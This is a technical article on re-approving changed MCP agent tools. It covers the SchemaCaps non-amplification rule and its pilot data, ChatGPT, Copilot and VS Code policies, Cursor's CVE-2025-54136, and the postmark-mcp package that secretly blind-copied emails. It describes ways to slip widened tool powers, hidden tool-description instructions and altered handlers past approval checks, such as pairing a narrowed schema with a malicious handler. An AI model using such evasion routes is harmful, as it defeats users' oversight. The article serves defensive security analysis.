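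Other software already tests whether a change widens permissions. Chrome disables an extension if an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, and the extension stays off until the user accepts (Google, *Permission warning guidelines*). AWS offers an optional check of whether an edited access policy grants anything that the existing version does not (*Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*). *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to the policies that limit an agent's tool calls. It applies a narrower policy automatically and requires approval for a broader one, so an attacker who manipulates the model can't quietly expand its permissions. SchemaCaps applies the test to the arguments of each tool.

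### Effective values and non-amplification

Comparing the two sets of calls is not quite enough, because a tool may act on a value that the call doesn't contain. Suppose `audience` were optional in `share_file`, and an update changed its default from "colleague" to "team". Both schemas would accept the same calls, but a call that omits `audience` would now share the file with a team instead of one colleague.

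SchemaCaps therefore works with *effective values*. An argument's effective value is its value in the call, or the schema's declared default if the call omits the argument. If the schema declares no default either, the effective value is "absent", written ⊥.

The rule looks at each declared argument and also at undeclared fields, meaning any extra fields that the schema lets a caller send. Let *V<sub>S</sub>(k)* be the set of effective values that argument or field *k* can have in calls that schema *S* accepts. An update satisfies *non-amplification* if

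*V<sub>S′</sub>(k) ⊆ V<sub>S</sub>(k)* for every *k*.

In words, no argument or extra field can have an effective value after the update that it could not have before.

Checking this inclusion alone would still miss the new default for `audience`, because "colleague" and "team" were both already possible values. SchemaCaps therefore does not re-bind silently if a declared default changes or disappears.

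Some widenings matter much more than others. Ameur and colleagues call an argument *authority-bearing* if its value helps determine what a call may reach or do, such as a destination address or an execution mode. A page size normally isn't authority-bearing. By default, SchemaCaps requires approval for any widening, whether or not the argument is authority-bearing, because a program would have to rely on an argument's name to infer its role. An optional *lexical* mode does this and requires fewer approvals.

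### How the re-binding rule works

When a server publishes a changed tool, the client compares the new definition with the approved one. It asks the user if any of these conditions holds:

1. The tool is new, so there is no approved schema to compare it with.
2. A risk hint has risen, for example because `readOnlyHint` went from true to false.
3. The schema now accepts undeclared fields that it used to reject.
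4. An argument can have an effective value that it could not have before.
5. A declared default has changed or disappeared.
6. The program that compares the schemas can't reach an answer.

If none of them holds, the client re-binds the approval without asking. It ignores changes to descriptions.

The condition about hints is compatible with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) warning that clients should not skip a confirmation because of an untrusted server's hint. When a hint changes to indicate more risk, the user is asked for approval again, so a false hint leads to only one unnecessary question. A change that indicates less risk should not relax any requirement. Because MCP treats missing hints as having their riskiest values, deleting `destructiveHint: false` has the same effect as setting it to true.

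SchemaCaps compares schemas using jsonsubschema, a checker that Habib and colleagues built. The checker first rewrites both schemas in a simpler standard form and splits them into parts that each cover one type of data. It then compares the parts using rules specific to each type. For text, it checks whether every string that one pattern allows also matches the other. For objects, it compares the required fields and the permitted values of each field.

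The checker returns "included", "not included" or "unknown". SchemaCaps requires a new approval when the result is "unknown". It also guards against a wrong "included" by generating sample calls from the new schema and looking for one that the old schema would have rejected.

### An added field, a shorter list and an opened object

Glama's directory shows the schema of `execute_command` in a copy of Desktop Commander. In essence, it is:

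```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["command", "timeout_ms"],
  "properties": {
    "command": { "type": "string" },
    "timeout_ms": { "type": "number" },
    "shell": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

In this example, the old version is the same schema without `shell`. Its last line makes the object *closed*, so a server that enforces the schema rejects any field the schema doesn't declare. So the only possible effective value of `shell` was ⊥. In the new version it can be ⊥ or any string, so the inclusion fails and the client prompts the user for a new approval.

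The result depends on that last line, because JSON Schema accepts undeclared fields unless the schema forbids them. If the old object had been *open*, a call could already have contained a field named `shell`, though the handler would have ignored it. Declaring the field as a string would then count as a narrowing under an inclusion test, because the old schema also accepted numbers and lists there. The definition of `share_file` has an open object, so if its maintainer adds an argument that emails the file's name to any address, an inclusion test alone will not detect a widening. Approving an open object therefore means accepting in advance any field the handler may later start to read.

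Suppose the maintainer of `share_file` removes "team" from the permitted audiences. This leaves one possible value instead of two and changes no default, so SchemaCaps re-binds the approval without asking the user. A client that pins the schema would ask. So would a client that checks compatibility, because calls that share with a team now fail. Those failures may annoy the user, but the schema shows no new capability for the agent.

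SchemaCaps requires a new approval when an update opens an object to undeclared fields. For example, a `delete_file` tool's schema might declare only `path` and forbid other fields. If an update deletes the line that forbids them, the agent can send extra fields, even though the update declares no new arguments and all old calls still work.

The handler determines whether the opened object is dangerous. If the handler reads only `path`, the extra fields have no effect. If it forwards the whole object to a storage provider, an agent could add `permanent: true` and bypass the recycle bin, making the tool's "reversible write" label false. SchemaCaps has to request a new approval in both cases because the schemas are the same.

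### What changed in 604 releases

Ameur and colleagues applied the rule to 604 releases of 39 public MCP server packages. Developers changed the input schemas of existing tools 1,197 times. The checker classified 580 of these changes as compatible, and 412 of the 580 (71%) widened at least one argument or opened an object. A client that checks only compatibility would have accepted all 412 without telling the user.

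To find out how many widenings gave agents meaningful new powers, the researchers first used the lexical labeller, which classifies arguments by name. It found 84 compatible changes that added or widened an authority-bearing argument. Two researchers then separately labelled 176 arguments without seeing the labeller's labels, and the third settled their 29 disagreements. This review confirmed 66 of the 84 changes and found 10 that the labeller had missed, for a total of at least 76.

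The researchers judged that 13% of the compatible changes and 18% of the widenings involved an authority-bearing argument. The true percentages may be higher, because they looked for missed cases only among arguments that developers had added to closed objects.

The arguments were sometimes hard to label. The annotators agreed on 84% of them, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.67. Most of the disagreement came from one annotator's 25 "unsure" answers. The team had also discarded an earlier round of labels because they were based on too structural an interpretation of authority. The same people designed the rule, labelled the arguments and settled the disputes, so an outside team might get a different result.

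The result also depends heavily on two packages, one of them an error-tracking server that added a region endpoint to 15 tools. Without these packages, only 22 of the 84 changes flagged by the labeller remain. When Ameur and colleagues repeatedly resampled the packages, the share of compatible changes that the labeller flagged ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%. The share with any widening varied less in relative terms, from 56% to 86%. Widening is therefore common across the sample, but the rate of authority-bearing changes is very uncertain.

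These ranges come from at most 20 releases each of popular npm packages and official servers that run on the user's machine, so they don't describe MCP servers in general. Hosted servers may change differently.

### How many approvals each rule requires

The pilot counted how often each rule would ask about a tool that the user had already approved.

| Rule | Approvals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
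| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | New behaviour behind the same definition |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | The same, and changes only in descriptions |
| Require approval unless the new schema's calls are included in the old one's | 693 | The same, behaviour that changes alongside a narrowing, and changed defaults |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | New behaviour behind the same schema, or alongside a narrowing or a new description |
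| Compatibility | 617 | All 412 compatible widenings, and new behaviour behind a compatible schema |
| SchemaCaps in lexical mode | 413 | As for SchemaCaps, and authority-bearing arguments with unfamiliar names |

For changes to existing tools, SchemaCaps needs about a third as many approvals as pinning whole definitions. The advantage is smaller if the user also has to approve new tools. Every rule requires approval for each of the 907 new tools, which brings the totals to 2,911 for pinning whole definitions and 1,552 for SchemaCaps.

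Compatibility and SchemaCaps require almost the same number of approvals, but mostly for different changes. Ameur and colleagues report how many changes SchemaCaps re-bound silently and how many of those were compatible, which is enough to work out the overlap:

| | Compatibility rule accepts | Compatibility rule requires approval |
|---|---|---|
| **SchemaCaps accepts** | 159 | 394 |
| **SchemaCaps requires approval** | 421 | 223 |

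These figures cover the 1,197 schema changes, which account for 644 of the 645 SchemaCaps approvals. The last one presumably came from a change outside the schema, such as a raised hint. Only 223 changes need approval under both rules. If a client switched from the compatibility rule to SchemaCaps, its users would see about as many approval requests as before. They would no longer have to approve 394 changes that mostly removed options or made arguments stricter, but they would have to approve 421 changes that previously went through unnoticed.

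Comparing SchemaCaps with the simpler inclusion rule in the table shows what effective values add. The simpler rule silently accepted 22 changes for which SchemaCaps required approval. SchemaCaps classified seven of these as amplifying and could not determine whether the other 15 were. The simpler rule still required more approvals overall, including about 70 that SchemaCaps avoided.

The lexical mode would remove another 232 questions, but its guesses are poor. A quarter of the arguments it flagged were not authority-bearing, and it found at most 60% of those that were. It missed `saveScript`, the headers of a webhook (a message that one program automatically sends to another), and an execution mode, among others. An attacker could also evade it by giving an argument a harmless-looking name.

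The 645 approvals over 21 months and 39 packages average about 0.8 per package per month. Someone with ten such servers could expect roughly eight approval requests a month, compared with about 24 if their client pinned whole definitions. The pilot capped the number of releases per package, so servers with frequent releases would cause more requests than this.

Nobody has measured how users would respond to these questions. Ameur and colleagues don't know how many of the 645 a user would consider unnecessary, and they warn that so many questions could still lead people to approve without reading. The researchers confirmed an authority-bearing argument in fewer than one in five widenings, so many questions would probably concern things like a new sorting option.

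A company that keeps consequence labels could reduce the number of re-approvals further by re-analysing a widened schema before asking a person to approve it. An analyst or a program would check whether the wider schema allows an effect outside the current label, and the company would ask for re-approval only if it does. The new `shell` argument might pass this check, because a tool that runs arbitrary commands should already have the label "irreversible, and sends data outside", and an agent could often start another shell from within a command. The argument deserves more attention if the company has relaxed the label because Desktop Commander blocks certain dangerous commands, since a filter written for one shell may not block the same action in another.

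### How reliable the comparison is

SchemaCaps proves part of its guarantee and only tests the rest. It uses Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that non-amplification composes. If version 2 of a tool permits nothing beyond version 1, and version 3 nothing beyond version 2, then version 3 permits nothing beyond version 1. A maintainer therefore can't expand what a tool permits through a series of updates that each pass the rule, as long as the rule classifies every update correctly.

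The proof doesn't cover the program that makes those judgements. To test the program, Ameur and colleagues wrote 48 regression tests, which check that known cases still give the right result after the code changes. They also built a benchmark of altered schemas small enough that the right answer can be computed exactly. The reviewed version of the rule silently re-bound 27 amplifying changes in this benchmark. They have since fixed the rule.

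The 27 failures show that a rule of this kind can easily go wrong even when its definition is sound. The corrected version does well on the benchmark, but the same team chose the 15 ways of altering a schema. The benchmark also leaves out features such as decimal numbers, text formats and string length limits, so errors involving those features could remain.

The researchers audited all 553 changes to real schemas that SchemaCaps had re-bound silently. They generated up to 100 calls from each new schema and checked whether the old schema would have accepted them. The old schemas would have accepted all 55,003 calls, and no declared default had changed or disappeared. Random calls can miss a rare combination of arguments, so this is good evidence that serious errors are uncommon, but it doesn't rule them out.

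Other researchers' tests of jsonsubschema, the checker underlying SchemaCaps, had more mixed results. Habib and colleagues reported that it could decide 94% of 8,548 pairs of real schemas and was right on all 298 pairs for which they had established the correct answer. Baazizi, Ghelli and colleagues (2026), in *JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization*, tested a later release on 1,056 comparisons between successive versions of published schemas. It answered 83.8% correctly and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, but it was wrong on 0.28%, or about three comparisons. It was also wrong on 23.4% of a set of 282 tests that researchers had written by hand to probe such tools.

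If the checker gives no answer, the worst result is that SchemaCaps prompts the user unnecessarily. If it wrongly returns "included", the client may accept a widened schema unless the sample calls expose the mistake. In the pilot, SchemaCaps generated sample calls for 467 comparisons, and none of them overturned an answer. Input schemas for MCP tools tend to be simpler than those in the harder tests, and only 20 comparisons ended in "unknown".

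"Unknown" results may become more common. research-hub's *Measuring tool input schema fidelity* notes that the MCP specification of July 2026 allows the full 2020-12 version of JSON Schema in a tool's input schema. That version includes conditional rules, such as "if the audience is public, an expiry date is required". The checker supports only Draft 4, a much older version, and can't handle many uses of "not" or schemas that refer to themselves.

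A better checker could solve much of this problem without any change to the rule. An algorithm can always decide inclusion eventually, but the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the schemas. Baazizi and colleagues reduced the time for common cases by looking early for contradictions between the new schema and the negation of the old one. If no call can satisfy the new schema and violate the old one, the change has not widened the schema. Their program answered 99.7% of the same 1,056 comparisons correctly, gave no wrong answers, and took a median of four milliseconds. It handles Draft 4 to Draft 7, except for the requirement that list items be unique, and developers can use a published method to translate newer schemas into one of these drafts.

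The agent can't use the tool until the comparison finishes. With the current checker, calls waited up to 10.5 seconds on the researchers' machine. A company could avoid this wait by running each comparison once and sending the result to all its clients.

Ameur and colleagues also demonstrated the rule inside an agent, but a script chose the tool calls instead of a language model. For the real packages, they replayed the schema changes without running the servers. The demonstration shows that a client can apply the rule and block a call, but not how often a model would use a newly added argument or what harm would follow.

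### Changes that the schema does not show

SchemaCaps can compare a default only if the schema declares it. Desktop Commander 0.1.35 introduced a `defaultShell` setting along with the `shell` argument. If the user changes this setting from bash to zsh, a call that omits `shell` runs in a different shell, but the schema stays the same. SchemaCaps treats the effective value as absent both before and after the change. It also treats a default as absent if the handler computes it, for example from the time of day.

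SchemaCaps can also miss important changes because it ignores descriptions. GitHub documented the new default for `private` in the argument's description, so SchemaCaps would have re-bound `create_repository` without asking the user. A client that pins the whole definition would have shown the user the change. SchemaCaps also doesn't check descriptions for hidden instructions like those in the WhatsApp attack, so a client would need a separate check for them.

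An attacker could exploit the rule that narrowing a schema needs no new approval. Suppose a malicious maintainer changes the handler of `share_file` to send a copy of every file to an outside server, and in the same release removes "team" from the permitted audiences. SchemaCaps accepts the update silently. A client that pins the schema would stop and ask for approval, but the reviewer would see only the removed option and would probably approve.

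Ameur and colleagues found with their artificial server that none of the rules requires approval if the maintainer changes the handler but leaves the definition alone. They list this as an open problem.

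## What ChatGPT and other clients do when an approved tool changes

SchemaCaps is a research proposal, and the clients people use today follow simpler rules. OpenAI publishes unusually detailed rules for ChatGPT. These rules differ between company workspaces, where an administrator approves tools for colleagues, and the public directory, where OpenAI reviews the tools.

### Frozen tool lists in company workspaces

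An administrator of a ChatGPT workspace can connect an MCP server and publish its tools to colleagues. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT then works from a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and their inputs. Changes the server's developer makes to them don't apply until an administrator reviews and publishes an update.

Suppose a company publishes its file server this way. The maintainer then adds `public` to the permitted audiences of `share_file` and creates a new tool, `delete_file`. ChatGPT continues to give the model the old definition of `share_file` and doesn't offer `delete_file`. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, an administrator who selects "Refresh" sees a diff of the old and new `share_file` definitions and finds `delete_file` switched off.

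A freeze like this would have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because someone would have had a chance to read the fact tool's new description before it reached the model. A refresh is also a good time to recheck labels, since the diff shows which definitions have changed. But the administrator still has to work out what the new text means for each label.

After a workspace approves a tool, a separate setting controls when its calls need confirmation. According to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, users have been able to choose since June 2026 whether connected apps ask for permission always, before making changes, or only before important changes. Business and Enterprise administrators control the defaults. Under the "important changes" setting, a tool that has become more harmful could run without a prompt if ChatGPT still treats its calls as unimportant.

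### From resubmission to automatic updates

Developers can also offer tools to the public as plugins, in a directory that ChatGPT shares with Codex. OpenAI used to freeze the definitions of these tools too. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Submit plugins* told developers who wanted to change a definition to rescan the server, submit a new version for review and publish it after approval. The forum user jbrodriguez reported that changing one tool description had no effect in ChatGPT, in a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*. OpenAI's support staff replied that even this change needed a new reviewed version.

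OpenAI has since replaced that rule with continuous review. It scans each published server daily, and developers can request an extra scan after an update (OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*). Each scan compares the tools' descriptions, schemas and risk hints with the published ones. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* sets out what happens next:

- If the developer has deleted a tool, OpenAI removes it from the published list at once.
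- If the developer has added a tool, users get it after it passes automated checks.
- If the developer has changed a tool, the old definition stays in use until the new one passes.

The change to each tool can pass the checks separately. In OpenAI's example, the developer of a notes plugin adds `create_note` and gives `search` a new `folder` argument. If the checks pass `create_note` but hold the change to `search`, users get the new tool and keep the old definition of `search`, without `folder`.

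The developer can correct a held update and request another scan, or appeal to OpenAI's review team. An update that passes the scan replaces the old definition without a reviewer approving it.

Developers still need a new review to change a plugin's listing or its skills, which are written instructions that come with the plugin. Moving to another host requires a new plugin. This is stricter than the official MCP registry, where a server can move and keep its name.

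Microsoft is making a similar change in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Until now, developers have had to list an agent's tools in a package and resubmit it after any change, which takes days to weeks. With "dynamic tool discovery", Copilot fetches the current definitions from the MCP server in each session and compares them with the last known set (Microsoft). Microsoft is releasing the feature to its own agents first.

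Automated classifiers screen every new or changed tool before Copilot activates it. They look for content that breaks Microsoft's responsible AI rules and for hidden instructions to the model. These checks address attacks like the one on WhatsApp. Microsoft doesn't mention checking whether a changed tool can do more than before, so a tool that adds an accurately described `public` option might well pass.

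Administrators can see in an agent's details that its tools may change, but Microsoft provides no separate switch to freeze them, so an administrator who objects has to block the whole agent. The server can also return different tools to different users, depending on their roles or subscriptions. A company that labels tools by their consequences would then need to collect definitions from several accounts, because one administrator's list may not include every tool colleagues can use.

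### A fixed definition with changing code

A developer can still change a tool's code after its definition is frozen or scanned. ChatGPT sends every call to the developer's live server, and OpenAI keeps a copy of the definition but not of the code. If a change affects only the server and the published definition still works, the developer can deploy it without a scan or review. OpenAI acknowledges that server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them.

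Suppose `share_file` is in the public directory with `destructiveHint` set to false, and the developer deploys a new handler that replaces a team's access list instead of adding to it. The tool's definition hasn't changed, so the next scan finds no difference. An administrator who refreshes the tools in a company workspace connected to the server sees no difference either. Users' calls have been removing people's access since the deployment.

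OpenAI's rules require the developer to change the hint in this case. `destructiveHint` must be true if a tool can cause an irreversible outcome, even if this happens only in some modes, through default arguments or indirect side effects. This rule is close to what a good consequence label needs, but it works only if the developer notices the new effect.

In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, another forum thread, a developer using the old submission process asked whether to upgrade the live server before submitting a new version. Reviewers would test the old code if the developer didn't upgrade first, but upgrading would give users the new code before anyone had approved it. An OpenAI employee confirmed that submission locks the tool list while calls still go to the live server.

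Support staff nevertheless told a developer in *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission* to resubmit even after backend-only changes. Resubmission could not have kept the changed code out of use, because ChatGPT was already sending calls to it. In its current documentation, OpenAI no longer asks developers to resubmit after such changes.

A frozen definition can prolong a mismatch. Suppose a company connects its own copy of GitHub's MCP server to ChatGPT, and an administrator refreshes the tools while the server runs version 1.4.0. If the operator then rolls the server back to 1.3.0, calls that specify only a name will create public repositories again, but the model will still read in the snapshot that they will be private until someone refreshes it. A client that fetched the definitions at the start of every session would give the model the correct default much sooner.

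### Errors, missing notices and waiting times

Changes that break the old definition are easier to notice. If the maintainer of `share_file` renames `path` to `file_path`, ChatGPT keeps sending `path` and the server rejects the call. OpenAI warns that calls can fail when the live server no longer matches the snapshot, and tells administrators to refresh the tools if a change is not backward compatible. However, the error message doesn't suggest an update, and ChatGPT doesn't notify the administrator that the tool needs review.

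Developers of published apps have had the same trouble. Shay-NoodleSeed reported in *MCP App updates / notification* that existing users had to reconnect an app after each new version. Users weren't notified, so it seemed to them that the app had stopped working. OpenAI's support staff called this a known limitation.

Changes that cause no errors are a bigger problem for labels than changes that do, because they give the administrator no reason to open the settings page. Administrators who refresh only after complaints will mostly review changes that broke something and will miss many that made a label stale. A regular check, say once a week, would avoid this bias, at least for changes that appear in the definition.

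Human review could also take weeks or months. One developer in the thread about server versions waited about two weeks for approval of an update. In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, one developer said their first review took about two and a half months, and another had waited almost two months to release a small interface fix. An OpenAI employee said that the company had slowed publication while it rebuilt its systems to handle more apps, and that most responses should now take less than a week.

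People whose reviews went quickly had little reason to complain, so these complaints don't show the typical wait. They do help explain why OpenAI moved to automated checks. Slow reviews can also keep labels wrong for longer. Under the old rule, a developer who found that a tool's read-only hint was false could fix it on the server immediately, but ChatGPT users would still have had the false hint until the review ended.

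### How eight products handled a widened schema

Few other companies describe in this much detail how they handle changed tools. So in September 2026, Ameur and colleagues examined eight products, not including ChatGPT, to find out what each does when an approved tool's input schema widens.

The researchers ran four of the products, including mcp-scan, against an artificial server that widened the schema of its file-reading tool during a session and then sent a notification that its tool list had changed. For the other four, they relied on source code or documentation.

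| Product | How the researchers examined it | Response to the wider schema |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK 1.31.0 | Ran it and read the source | Sent a call that only the new schema allows, without comparing the schemas |
| MCP Python SDK 2.2.0 and 1.27.0 | Ran both and read the source | The same |
| Vercel AI SDK 7.0.123 | Ran it and read the source | Silent by default; an optional check reports that the tool changed |
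| mcp-scan 0.4.2 | Ran it and read the source | No warning, because it compares only descriptions |
| VS Code 1.139.1 | Read the source | Keeps the approval, because it identifies the tool by name |
| Claude Code 2.1.285 | Documentation only | Loads the new list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop 2.16120.0 | Documentation only | Not determinable |
| Cursor 3.22 | Documentation only | Not determinable; its list of allowed tools uses names |

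A widened schema does not trigger a new approval request in any of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine. The documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor doesn't describe a check for widened schemas, but the researchers could not observe how either program behaves, and both may do more than is documented.

The survey shows that the three development kits don't automatically protect users when an approved tool changes, but applications built with them may. A kit passes messages between a program and a server, and the program's developer decides when to ask the user. Both official MCP kits can pass a list-changed notice to the developer's own code, which could compare the definitions and block the tool.

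The finding about VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has clearer consequences for users. Suppose a user permanently allows `share_file` when it can share only with colleagues and teams. If the maintainer later adds `public` as an option, the approval still applies because the tool's name hasn't changed, and a call that creates a public link can run without a prompt. A user who confirms every call is at less risk because the confirmation request would show the new value.

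### Cursor's approval by name

*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes a flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor, that had already shown the danger of tying an approval to a name. A software project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers for Cursor to run on the user's machine. Each entry has a name, the command that starts the server, and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry when it first appeared. After that, it recognised the entry by name alone, so if someone changed the command or its arguments, Cursor ran the new version without asking.

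Teams often keep this file in a shared repository, so anyone with write access could change what ran on a colleague's machine whenever the colleague opened the project.

Cursor agrees, saying in an advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) that an attacker could gain lasting remote control over what code ran by modifying a configuration file the user already trusted, either in a shared repository or on the user's own machine. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official record of the flaw, lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected and rates the severity 7.2 out of 10. In an assessment added on 4 August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

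The researchers, who work for the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the problem, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers an approval request. Such a strict comparison causes some unnecessary prompts, but the burden should be small because people probably edit these entries much less often than maintainers edit tool definitions.

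A hash of the tool definitions would not have prevented the attack, because a client has to start a local server before it can request the tool list, and by then the changed command has already run. Clients therefore need to check the launch configuration before they start a server and the tool definitions afterwards. Cursor's fix covers the first check, but it can miss a change in the software a configuration entry starts if the entry itself stays the same, for example when the command names a package without a version.

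### Chrome's comparison of permission warnings

Web browsers have dealt with changing add-ons for much longer than agents have. Chrome disables an extension when an update increases its privileges. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* explains that Chrome checks for an increase by comparing the warning messages that go with the permissions, rather than the permissions themselves, which makes the rule relevant to consequence labels.

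Some permissions, such as the one for storing data, have no warning because Chrome's developers consider them relatively harmless. Adding one of these never disables an extension. Other permissions are already covered by broader ones. An extension that can read the user's browsing history can also work out the most visited sites, so an update that requests the list of top sites adds no new warning.

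A client could follow the same principle by asking for re-approval only when a new analysis finds effects outside a tool's label. It would accept any update that left `share_file` a "reversible write", however many other details had changed. This approach would be safe only if the analysis were good enough to catch such effects.

Chrome enforces its permissions, so an extension without access to the browsing history can't read it, even if an update adds code to do so. An MCP tool can act contrary to its label unless the company restricts the server separately. Even in Chrome, an update can misuse a permission that the user granted long ago for a good reason.

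Chrome also keeps a record of every permission that a user has granted and not revoked. If an extension has a permission in version 1, drops it in version 2 and restores it in version 3, Chrome does not ask people who installed version 1 to approve it again. A similar rule for tools would need care, because a company may have approved sharing data with outsiders years earlier, when the tool handled less sensitive data than it does now.

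A developer can lose many users when Chrome disables an extension. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes an update that added a permission to change website settings such as access to cookies, the camera and the microphone. Chrome disabled the extension and asked users to approve the change. The extension lost 50,000 users within a few days, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day.

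Losses like this give developers a reason to request broad permissions in the first version, when users expect a prompt anyway. Tool developers could respond similarly to a rule like SchemaCaps, by publishing an open input schema at the start so that arguments added later don't count as widening it.

### Fixed definitions on Windows

Microsoft took a stricter approach when it announced MCP support for Windows 11 in May 2025. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) listed requirements for including a server in the Windows registry of MCP servers. The server's tool definitions must not change at runtime, and its developer must sign the code, give the package a verifiable identity, declare the privileges the server needs, and have its exposed interfaces tested. Microsoft said these requirements might change and that the first private preview might not enforce all the security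 features.

Microsoft's later preview documentation has a matching technical rule, which requires a server that runs in the protected environment on Windows to include its tool list in the manifest of its installation package. The definitions and the local code arrive together, so an analyst who labels a package knows which code belongs to which definition. ChatGPT's snapshot isn't tied to specific code in this way, because the developer's server runs elsewhere. But a packaged server can still access the internet, so a remote service it uses, such as the storage provider behind `share_file`, may change without a new package.

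The protected environment also limits what a server can do if its label is wrong. The server runs under a separate account and has no access to the user's files by default. A server that needs files has to declare this in its package, and the user decides whether to allow it. However, if the user grants file access to one server, every other server in the same application gets it too. A label based on a tool being unable to read the user's files could then become outdated even if the tool and its package haven't changed.

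## The postmark-mcp update and the limits of version pinning

The npm package postmark-mcp was a server that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial delivery service. In September 2025, its publisher changed the server's code without changing its tool definitions. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, reports that the package worked as described up to version 1.0.15. From version 1.0.16, it sent a blind copy (BCC) of outgoing emails to an address at a domain that Koi links to the publisher.

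Postmark says it had no involvement with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. According to Koi, the publisher had copied the code from Postmark's official GitHub repository, added one line and used the same name on npm.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first release to 15 September and version 1.0.18, the last it lists, to 17 September. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, also dates 1.0.16 to 17 September. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, and the package was gone from npm by that day. Koi says the publisher deleted it after Koi asked for an explanation. The harmful versions were therefore available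 for about eight days. By Snyk's dates, the package had been out for only two days before the harmful versions appeared, although Koi writes as if users had trusted it for months.

Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, and ThaiCERT gives a total of 1,643, which is plausible for a package that lasted ten days. Koi guessed that a fifth of the weekly downloads represented active users, which would mean 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the publisher would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The true number could be much lower, because one user or an automated system can download a package many times.

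### What the update did to the label

The package's `sendEmail` tool takes a recipient, a subject, the text and a few optional arguments. An email can't be recalled, so a careful analyst would have labelled the tool "irreversible, sends data outside" from the start. That label was still true after the update. A narrower label became false:

| Label for `sendEmail` | Up to 1.0.15 | From 1.0.16 |
|---|---|---|
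| Irreversible, sends data outside | True | True |
| Irreversible, sends the message only to the address in `to` | True | False |

The narrower label matters to a company that lets agents email colleagues without approval but requires approval for outside addresses. After the update, a message to a colleague was also blind-copied to an outside address, and nobody had to approve it. Requiring approval for every email would not have made the company much safer, because the approver would have seen the recipient and the text but not the blind copy. The tool's reply to the model also omitted the blind copy, listing only the intended recipient and the subject.

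The update did not change the tool's definition. Snyk found only one notable difference between the code of 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, the BCC line added inside the handler, and the input schema has no BCC argument. A definition hash would have matched, and SchemaCaps would have carried the approval over. The server also reported its version as 1.0.0 whichever release was running, so a client that relied on that number would not have noticed the update either.

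The server had a second sending tool, `sendEmailWithTemplate`. Its handler has no BCC line in the 1.0.18 code that Snyk published, so the narrower label would have stayed true for that tool. Koi's statement that the package copied every email is therefore slightly too broad, at least for this release.

### A launch command that fetches the latest release

Many users start a local MCP server with npx, a program that downloads an npm package and runs it with the user's own permissions. The client's configuration might contain this entry:

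```json
{
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "postmark-mcp@latest"]
}
```

The `-y` option skips the install prompt, and `@latest` requests the newest release every time the client starts the server. Someone who approved this entry when 1.0.15 was the newest release would have run the altered code after a later restart. Cursor's strict comparison of configuration entries would not have caught this. The 2025 paper *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes running the latest version as common practice.

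*Version pinning* means fixing the exact release that will run, so that updates happen only on purpose. If the entry had requested `postmark-mcp@1.0.15`, the user would have kept the harmless code. But pinning preserves whatever version the user chose, so someone who first installed the server on 20 September and pinned the current release would have kept the version that copied emails. Deleting the package from npm did not remove it from users' machines, where it could have gone on sending blind copies.

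### Dependencies under an exact version

Pinning an exact version keeps the server's own code from changing, since npm doesn't let a publisher reuse a version number for different code, but the dependencies can still change. The package file of postmark-mcp 1.0.18 lists five, all with version ranges. One, the `postmark` library, passes each email to the delivery service. A BCC line added in a later 4.x release of that library would do the same harm, and new installations of the same server release would pick it up.

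A developer could try to solve this by replacing the ranges with exact versions. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) tested how much this helps by simulating a year of installations for 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm, with and without exact versions for all direct dependencies. Exact versions reduced the median number of dependencies that could still change on their own only from 65 to 60.

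The effect is small because most dependencies are indirect. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones, and other maintainers choose the version ranges for the indirect ones. In projects with more than about 498 dependencies, pinning the direct ones increased the number that could change. When two parts of a program need the same package, npm tries to find one version that suits both. If one part requires an exact version that the other can't use, npm installs two copies, and each copy has its own dependencies, with their own version ranges.

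An attacker can exploit an open version range without touching the software that people reviewed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration by the security company SafeDep. A harmless Python script names a dependency but no version, and the program that runs the script looks up the current version each time. The attacker publishes a malicious version of the dependency after the review, so the reviewer couldn't have caught it.

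### Lockfiles, container digests and source commits

Other kinds of pin cover more than the server's own package.

| Pin | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact package version | The server's own code | Its dependencies and the program that runs it |
| Lockfile with integrity hashes | The version and content of every installed package | The language runtime, the operating system and anything the server downloads later |
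| Container digest | Every file in the image, including the runtime | Settings, credentials, files from outside the image and anything the server downloads later |
| Source commit | The source text | The build and any dependencies without a lockfile |

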